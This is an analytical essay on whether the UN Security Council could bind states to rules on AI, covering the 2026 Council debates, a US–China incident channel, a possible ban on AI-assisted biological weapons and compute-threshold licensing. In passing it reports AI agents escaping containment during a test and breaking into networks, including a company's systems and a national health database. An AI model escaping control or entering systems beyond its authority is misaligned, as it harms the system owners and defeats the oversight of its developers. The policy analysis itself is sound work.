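**China** wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and called for a global framework with broad consensus. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that every country had the right to choose its own AI technology, and criticised exclusive groups that force others to take sides. He asked states to act firmly against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs, and to leave final decisions about military AI to humans. His statement appears in Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026).

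A country can support the UN without supporting rules made by the Council. Fu wanted developing countries to have more representation and a stronger voice, which they would get more easily in the General Assembly. China had also preferred larger forums during the Council's votes on weapons in space. It has promoted a separate intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and invited other countries to join.

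**Russia**'s deputy ambassador agreed that humans must keep control of AI, but said that each state should decide on the necessary controls itself and that international dialogue had to be inclusive, based on consensus and conducted between governments (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). This position seems to leave little room for binding rules from the fifteen-member Council, and it fits Russia's complaint in 2025 about pre-empting other talks. In the 2025 debate, Russia had spoken mainly about the economy, warning that rich countries would gain more from AI than poor ones.

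France went furthest in supporting UN rules. Barrot said that AI's capabilities should not outpace people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged governments to write common rules within the UN, strengthen safeguards and set up a global mechanism for governing AI.

**The United Kingdom's** foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the executives were right when they told governments in stark terms that the companies could not be left to prevent disaster alone. He wanted governments to ensure that AI was safe and its developers transparent, and to prepare better for accidents. But he looked to the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, for global standards, so Britain's next step does not seem to be a draft resolution in the Council.

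So two permanent members wanted common international rules, one supported a UN framework without committing itself to the Council, and two objected to international control. The United States objected to global rules as such, while Russia objected mainly to who would make them and how, so in principle there is more room to negotiate with Russia.

### The American and Chinese arrangement on incidents

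The United States was more willing to deal with China directly. President Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit on the day of the Council's briefing. Before the visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. By early October, the Center on International Cooperation had described a narrow deal between the two countries on AI incidents.

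This is the closest any government has come to meeting one of the briefers' requests, and it happened outside the Council. Notification is a modest commitment, since telling a rival about an accident does not limit what either country builds. It can still prevent a dangerous mistake, for example when an escaped agent breaks into a foreign network and the victim suspects a deliberate attack. But a bilateral arrangement covers only two governments, so it would give Australia, whose health database an American company's agent had entered, no right to a warning.

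### The open debate of 24 November 2026

An informal group of Council experts on technology, peace and security met for the first time on 18 November, Global Issues reports. Six days later the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Guterres asked governments to agree on common baselines for frontier AI, common methods for evaluating and verifying its risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. He wanted AI companies to be accountable, as makers of aircraft and medicines are.

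Guterres told the Council that it had a special duty to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace. But according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he presented the General Assembly's scientific panel and Global Dialogue as the way to build cooperation on AI. He did not ask the Council to write the rules itself.

He also repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which in September 2025 he had wanted governments to conclude by 2026. A week before the November debate, about 100 countries had tried and failed to start negotiations in Geneva. Their failure strengthens the complaint that treaty talks are too slow for this technology. It also shows how many governments would have to change their minds before rules on military AI became possible in any forum.

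China again called for the UN to be the main channel, and added a warning against "overstretching the concept of national security". Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) places the phrase beside complaints about technological barriers and rival blocs, so China was probably referring to American restrictions on technology trade. The warning could also be an argument against treating AI in general as a matter for the Council.

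### Five gaps and the question of a threat to the peace

The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, subtitled "Aware but Unwired", examines why so much discussion has led to so little action. It identifies five gaps:

- The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on the risks of AI.
- It does not consistently consider AI in its work on particular countries.
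- Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible when AI causes harm.
- It has not worked out when AI amounts to a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the Charter.
- It lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as monitoring sanctions.

The expert group that met in November may help with the first gap, but it is informal and has no authority to investigate. The third gap is harder to close. In the Hugging Face case, investigators could trace the attack to OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI had not ordered it. The Council usually directs its demands at a state or an armed group, and neither was behind this attack.

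The centre considers a new committee on AI unrealistic because the permanent members do not agree on one. It recommends adapting existing practices, for example by holding regular briefings on AI and including AI in reports on particular conflicts. It expects the most resistance to rules on military AI, because permanent members are developing such systems, and less resistance to using AI in peacekeeping and conflict prevention. This advice is sensible for the Council's daily work, but it would not produce general rules for AI companies.

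The centre also argues that the debates themselves help form customary law, because governments keep repeating ideas such as "meaningful human control". That seems optimistic, because speeches carry little weight while armies are giving weapons more autonomy. Opponents can also use the debates to put their objections on record.

The fourth gap matters most for binding rules, which usually depend on a finding under Article 39. In 2025 the Council's members were willing to call AI a potential threat if misused, but that may not be enough for such a finding. The Council would also have to decide what the threat was. It could hardly be AI as a whole, because members also praise AI for predicting famines and helping to clear mines.

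The three dangers that speakers raised most often would fit Article 39 to different degrees. A terrorist group using AI to develop a biological weapon would fit easily, given the Council's earlier findings on terrorism and on such weapons. An AI-run cyberattack would probably qualify if it shut down a country's hospitals or power supply. Talmon thinks a general threat should be connected with the use of force, and a break-in at a software company is much further from that.

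Loss of control is the least settled case. The nearest precedent may be disease, which also crosses borders without an attacker, but the Council treated Ebola and COVID-19 differently. Supporters of a finding can cite the incidents of 2026. Opponents can answer that these caused limited damage, and that the catastrophe Bengio and Amodei fear has not begun.

The legal uncertainty would not stop Council members who wanted to act, because they make the legal judgment themselves. However, the United States could veto a resolution, and in September 2026 it rejected even the idea of global governance for AI.

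## What a binding resolution on AI could and could not do

In the autumn of 2026, the United States would almost certainly have vetoed any binding resolution on AI. But American policy had reversed in the nine months after the Council's December 2024 meeting, and an election or a serious accident could reverse it again. If the permanent members did agree to act, the result would depend on which job they gave the Council, whom the duties covered and whether anyone could check that states complied.

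### Four jobs for the Council

The Council could write rules for AI itself, as it did for terrorism, or it could take a treaty that other governments had negotiated and impose it on states that refused to join. It could also impose temporary rules while treaty talks continued, or enforce a treaty after the treaty's own agency reported a violation.

Writing the rules would be the hardest task for the Council's members, because they would have to agree on both the threat and the remedy with no treaty to copy. According to *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022), Nindler argued in 2019 that the UN could be seen as responsible for reducing existential risks, including those from superintelligent AI. Nindler reasoned that reducing such risks is a global public good, and that the UN has already taken responsibility for many such goods. This supports a role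 for the UN as a whole, but does not show that the Council's fifteen members should write the rules.

The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* asks the Council to clarify how AI relates to findings under Article 39, in Chapter VII of the UN Charter, and what the Council could do after such a finding. Chesterman (2025), reviewing a book on Council reform, lists AI among the existential threats that test the Council's mandate and legitimacy. He suggests that the deeper problem may be the gap between what people expect of the Council and what governments are prepared to deliver.

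Extending an AI treaty to countries that have not joined would solve a problem that designers of such treaties take seriously, which is that those countries could catch up while members pause. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

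They expect to bring other states in with benefits such as access to AI infrastructure, and with sanctions where benefits are not enough. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar proposal on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies on denying AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries that do not join.

A Council resolution could bind countries that had not joined an AI treaty on the day of the vote, much as Resolution 1373 imposed parts of the terrorist financing convention on states that had not joined it. These countries would have the treaty's duties without its rights, such as a vote on who runs the agency that inspects them. The Council could reduce this unfairness by copying only the treaty's central prohibition and leaving the other duties to states that choose to join.

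The Council could order a few basic duties on AI for three years, ending earlier if a treaty entered into force. Egypt, Switzerland and others asked for a similar arrangement in 2004, with duties that would expire or give way to a treaty. Scher and colleagues describe a staged route to their full agreement, and a temporary resolution could serve as an early stage.

Existing weapons treaties already give the Council the job of enforcement. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect nuclear sites and report what it finds but has no authority to act. Its board can refer a state to the Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

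The record of such referrals is mixed. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, but the Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. A four-year delay would be very long for a response to a dangerous AI project. In 2013 the Council ordered Syria to give up its chemical weapons, but in 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over later attacks.

Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, treaty members could take unresolved matters to the General Assembly and the Security Council. The draft on the book's website gives the Council a smaller role. If there is credible evidence that any state is trying to develop superintelligence, treaty members may take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, they should try other steps first. These include an appeal to the Security Council, listed after sanctions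 and visa bans.

This probably gives the Council too small a role. The draft justifies strikes as self-defence, but Article 51 of the Charter recognises that right when "an armed attack occurs", and training an AI model is not an armed attack. A treaty also cannot authorise its members to use force against a country that never joined it. The Council can authorise force under Chapter VII, so the members would need its approval to use force lawfully against outsiders.

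The Council would still depend on governments volunteering to carry out such a decision. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), Chesterman recalls that under Article 43 of the Charter, governments were to make forces available to the Council through special agreements, but no government has ever concluded one.

### A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons

The Council has several ways to write the ban that Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026, and some would add little to Resolution 1540. The table lists six possible duties for states.

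| Possible duty | What Resolution 1540 already requires | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Make it a crime for non-state actors to use AI to make or acquire biological weapons | A law prohibiting them from making or acquiring such weapons, whatever tools they use | An express duty to use criminal law |
| Punish preparation, such as asking an AI model how to make a pathogen more dangerous | A ban on attempts | An offence that applies at an earlier stage |
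| Punish anyone who knowingly provides AI for this purpose | A ban on assistance | Very little |
| Make AI developers test for dangerous biological abilities and block harmful requests | Nothing specific | Duties on lawful companies |
| Restrict the release of models that fail these tests | Export controls, if a control list covers the model | A common minimum rule |
| Make companies that sell custom DNA screen orders and customers | General controls on related materials | A specific duty to screen |

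Punishing preparation would go further than Resolution 1540. But intent would be hard to prove, as it was with terrorist travel, because a vaccine researcher, a novelist and a terrorist might all ask a model similar questions. The offence would need a clear requirement that the person intended to make a weapon, or governments could use it against scientists they distrusted.

The most important rules that a binding resolution on AI could add concern companies. If a model gives dangerous help to a stranger, its developer has probably not "assisted" in any criminal sense, because the developer did not know what the stranger was doing. Resolution 1540 does not require states to make developers check for such dangers beforehand.

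Restricting release mainly affects companies that publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. A government could already put some weights on its national export-control list, but under Resolution 1540 its decision would not clearly bind any other country.

Screening DNA orders might do more for security than any duty specific to AI. A model can give instructions, but an attacker still needs genetic material, equipment and laboratory skill. A supplier that checks its customers can stop a dangerous order whatever software the customer used.

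If the Council kept Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor, the prohibitions on private activity would not cover a laboratory doing biological defence research for its government. This exemption would suit the permanent members and leave government weapons programmes to the Biological Weapons Convention.

To act under Chapter VII, the Council could easily find a threat to the peace, because it already treated the proliferation of biological weapons as one in 2004. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that on 7 December 2026 António Guterres warned a working group on the Biological Weapons Convention that AI risked dramatically increasing the threat from these weapons. The Council would only have to decide that AI could help with such weapons, not that AI itself threatened the peace.

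A short resolution that covered only the criminal offences could probably get all fifteen votes on the Security Council. China has asked states to act firmly against terrorist misuse of AI. The United States rejects global governance of AI, but in September 2025 Donald Trump pledged to promote an AI system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, according to a news feed carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. American diplomats could present the resolution as an update to Resolution 1540.

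Russia might use the negotiations to revive its accusations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. In November 2022 it asked the Council to investigate them under the convention, but only Russia and China voted for the draft. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained.

India will be an important guide to opinion outside the Council. In October 2026 it again warned that terrorists might obtain weapons of mass destruction, and it asked for "non-discriminatory" implementation of the chemical and biological conventions (The New Indian Express, *India urges global vigilance over transfer of sensitive weapons technology*, 2026). India could more easily accept an offence that applied equally everywhere than a rule that let a few countries decide who may have advanced AI models.

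The duties on developers would be much harder to pass. The United States would probably see mandatory testing as the international control it has rejected. China would have reason to resist limits on publishing model weights, since Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish theirs.

**The capacity to comply.** Any state can add an offence to its criminal code, although many have been slow to pass the laws on biological weapons that they are already required to pass. Few states could test an AI model. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, list AI safety institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. A country with no AI developers would not need an institute to regulate its own companies, but it would have to rely on other governments' tests of the models its people use.

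The 1540 Committee's experts could check whether states had passed AI laws by adding rows to each state's matrix, but they could not inspect laboratories. Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties but no independent inspection body. According to Wasil and colleagues, the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme that came to light only through defectors. They add that the United States rejected one proposed method of verifying the convention because it might expose companies' confidential information. AI companies could make the same objection to inspectors who wanted to examine their models.

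A test result can also be hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but a model that does well is not necessarily dangerous. It may answer exam questions correctly without being able to help a beginner make anything. Righetti's hypothetical alternative is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. A UN committee could check whether a country requires testing, but would struggle to judge whether the tests were any good.

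### A licence for the largest training runs

Yoshua Bengio asked the Council for a much more ambitious measure, the licensing of frontier AI. A resolution could do this by requiring every state to prohibit anyone on its territory from training a model with more than a set amount of computation without a national authority's approval.

Developers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that chips carry out. Models trained with more FLOP tend to be more capable, so regulators can use a threshold as a first filter for models that need closer attention. The filter is rough, because a small model trained on biological data might be more useful to a weapons maker than a large general one. For that reason, President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

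Scholefield and colleagues compare thresholds in existing laws with those in treaty proposals by Miotti and Wasil, Tolga Bilge, Trager and colleagues, and the campaign group PauseAI. The proposed thresholds differ greatly. The rough figures in the last column are based on the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip that can perform up to 990 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, it completes about 4.3 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days.

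| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | H100 chips needed to reach it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | Fewer than one |
| 10²³ | Bilge | 23 |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | 230 |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI; the EU's AI Act | 2,300 |
| 10²⁶ | Biden's 2023 order; a vetoed California bill | 23,000 |

At a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the duty would reach only developers with access to chips worth roughly $700 million at 2025 prices. At 10²¹, it would reach a student who used one chip for just over three weeks. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, took about four times the upper limit.

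#### Who would need a licence

The Council has regulated lawful companies before. Banks freeze accounts because of Resolution 1373, and airlines hand over passenger data because of Resolution 2396. But in both cases governments used the companies to find terrorists among their customers. A licensing rule for AI would restrict AI companies' main business, which their governments usually want to encourage.

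Government projects would be harder to regulate. If the Council copied Resolution 1540's definition of a non-State actor, a company training a model under contract for a defence ministry might need no licence, even though the model could be just as dangerous as one trained without such a contract. If the rule covered governments too, it would restrict the permanent members' military research. It would also raise a legal objection under Article 26 of the Charter, which lets the Council propose plans for regulating armaments but does not clearly let it impose them.

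A duty to have a licensing system would also achieve little without conditions for granting a licence, because a government that wanted to attract data centres could approve every application. The Council could require secure storage of model weights, outside testing and reports of serious incidents, but it could not require proof that a model was safe. As Scholefield and colleagues report, Britain's AI Security Institute accepts that current tests cannot certify that a model is safe.

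#### How the number would change

A fixed computation threshold permits more capable models over time, because better algorithms let developers train them with less computation. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Heim and Koessler, who study computing thresholds, suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. The Council could update its threshold in three ways.

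| Method | Who would have to agree | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A new resolution | Nine members, with no veto | One permanent member could freeze the number |
| A decision by an implementation committee | All fifteen members | Even an elected member could freeze it |
| A decision by an outside technical body | Whoever that body's rules specify | Governments might reject a number they had not approved |

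The Council has let committees decide technical questions before. Its 2006 sanctions on North Korea banned the supply of listed nuclear and missile goods and let a committee add other items. But that committee was extending restrictions on one isolated country. Members would be much less likely to agree on lowering a limit that affected their own companies. The 1540 Committee has sometimes failed to agree even on its yearly programme of work.

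An outside body with the right voting rules could act faster. The If Anyone Builds It draft creates an agency whose director-general may change the threshold immediately when waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the agency's executive council approves it. The council has fifteen seats, including five for the Security Council's permanent members, and no member has a veto. If the members cannot agree within 24 hours, a majority decides.

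The Security Council could try something similar by borrowing its rule for removing names from its al-Qaeda list. Experts could propose a new threshold, which would become binding after 30 days unless all fifteen members objected. The permanent members would probably insist on a way to refer the threshold back to the Council, where each could use its veto.

It is also unclear who the experts should be. The General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI to give every country the same evidence, not to set binding limits. The Council could turn to the International Civil Aviation Organization on passenger records, but no comparable agency exists for AI.

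#### Who would check

Large training runs are easier to detect than an individual's misuse of a chatbot. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because developing frontier AI requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips. They propose locating these chips and placing them in monitored facilities.

Under the draft by If Anyone Builds It, states would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites. Inspectors there could use sealed cameras, measure power consumption and rerun declared work to confirm what the chips had done. Running at half speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach the draft's main limit of 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could not easily exceed it. Inspectors could also demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours if a majority of the agency's council agreed.

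All this would require an inspectorate and the consent of the states it inspected. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes as the best precedents for binding rules with technical inspections. In both regimes, states accepted inspectors by treaty. The Council forced Iraq to accept weapons inspectors in 1991, but Iraq had just lost a war. No permanent member would accept forced inspections of its leading AI companies.

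*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects other objections to copying the IAEA, including the speed of AI development and the prominence of private companies in it. The speed makes it harder to leave the rules to the Council, which took years to respond to Iran. Private companies are less of a legal obstacle, because states can regulate them, but inspectors would have many more commercial secrets to protect.

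Without an inspectorate, a committee would again be limited to reviewing national laws. It could confirm that a country had created a licensing office, but not whether a data centre had run an unlicensed model.

#### When the United States or China breaks the rule

If an American company trained a model above the threshold without a licence and its government did nothing, the United States would have breached its duty under Article 25. Yet it could block a letter of criticism from the committee, which would need consensus to send one, and veto any sanctions in the Council. China could do the same for a Chinese company.

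The breach might still have some consequences. Other governments could cite it when deciding whether to allow the model into their markets, and a national court might take it into account. But the Council could penalise only countries that have neither a veto nor a protector with one, and according to Scher and colleagues, most frontier development happens in the United States and China, which both have vetoes.

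A licensing resolution would therefore make more sense after those two countries had reached an agreement and could check each other's compliance. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) describes a much smaller first step, a channel for AI incidents. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a new dialogue in Shenzhen on "superintelligence", in which the two governments would share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports his view that they would keep competing. Shared tests could eventually provide common conditions for a licence, but neither government has agreed to limit what it trains.

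#### Could it pass?

The Council would find it harder to justify a finding of a threat to the peace for AI than for biological weapons, because training a large model is lawful and people use most models for ordinary work. On Talmon's view of its powers, the Council could regulate training that it linked to a danger to peace, but not the AI industry as such.

Supporters could cite the incidents of 2026. Stanciuc reports that Bengio told the Council the dangers were "real and imminent", which would answer an objection like Pakistan's in 2004 that the danger was not imminent. But OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of systems the company had already trained, so the incident is better evidence for rules on testing and containment than for a limit on the size of training runs.

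A sponsor might win several votes. France and Greece joined South Korea and three other governments in organising a Council meeting on AI in April 2025, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Denmark and Greece signed the joint statement of December 2025, and Panama has called for international regulation. However, Denmark, Greece and Panama are elected members, and all three leave the Council at the end of 2026. Russia might object less to a licensing rule than to other international controls, because national authorities would issue the licences. An American veto would defeat the resolution even if the other fourteen members voted for it.

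Most countries could comply with a high threshold fairly easily, since they have no data centre large enough to reach it. A short law and a named authority might be enough. A low threshold would require them to monitor universities and cloud companies, and many would probably adopt the rules without enforcing them.

### Should the Council try?

The case for Council action is clearest in an emergency. If a company discovered that its newest model could guide beginners through making a dangerous virus, the Council could, within days, order every state to stop the release of similar models. A treaty would take months to bind enough countries, even if its text were ready for signature. The order could be short and temporary, and it could be useful even if its threshold for deciding which models to cover were imperfect.

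The Council's speed is a weaker argument for using it to set up permanent licensing. It can vote quickly, but states would still need laws, trained officials, tests and a way to count computation. The passenger-record systems show how long that can take, even with a simpler technology and an agency ready to write the standards.

Covering every country matters more for AI than for many other subjects, because a developer can rent chips in another country and anyone can download an open model. Bengio told the Council that AI working outside human control was a danger no one could contain alone, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). If a rule covered every country, even the least careful government could not use the excuse that it had never agreed. But the rule would not give that government the ability or the will to enforce it,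 as the uneven results of Resolution 1540 show.

Under a binding resolution, the states most able to build dangerous AI would be writing rules that nobody could enforce against them. The permanent members can also veto enforcement of the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, and those treaties are still worth having, but other countries chose to join them and received something in return. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons help their members with peaceful uses of nuclear energy and chemistry. The Council can invite rich states to share AI technology, but Egypt's experience with passenger data suggests that poorer states should not count on getting it.

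A licensing rule could therefore provoke a stronger backlash than Resolution 1540 did. Few governments wanted private groups to have nuclear weapons, whereas almost all want a share of AI's economic benefits. Companies that had already trained large models could keep selling them while newcomers applied for permission. The rule might thus protect the power of a few countries and companies, which Sierra Leone asked for rules to limit. Governments that felt cheated could pass a token law and avoid real cooperation, which the Council would have trouble proving.

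A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons carries less of this risk because no government defends such weapons. But such a narrow resolution might achieve very little. Council members could repeat a prohibition from 2004 and claim to have dealt with AI. The resolution would be worth the effort only if it included duties on developers or DNA suppliers, or persuaded more states to pass the laws that Resolution 1540 already requires.

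A binding resolution could help or hinder talks on an AI treaty. Guterres wants a multilateral framework with credible and independent oversight, and he wants every country to have a voice in building it. A weak resolution might make the permanent members less interested in such a framework, especially if a treaty would also cover their own military systems. But earlier resolutions did not stop governments from making or joining treaties. Most states joined the terrorism financing convention after Resolution 1373, and the convention on nuclear terrorism followed Resolution 1540.

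Those examples are only partly reassuring, because the financing convention was already complete in 2001 and governments had been negotiating the other convention for six years by 2004. Governments have no agreed text on frontier AI, so the Council's version could become the starting point for everything that followed. An expiry date would help prevent this, as would a clause ending the resolution once a treaty entered into force. The permanent members refused to include either in Resolution 1540, even though their companies had much less to lose from it than they would from binding rules on AI.
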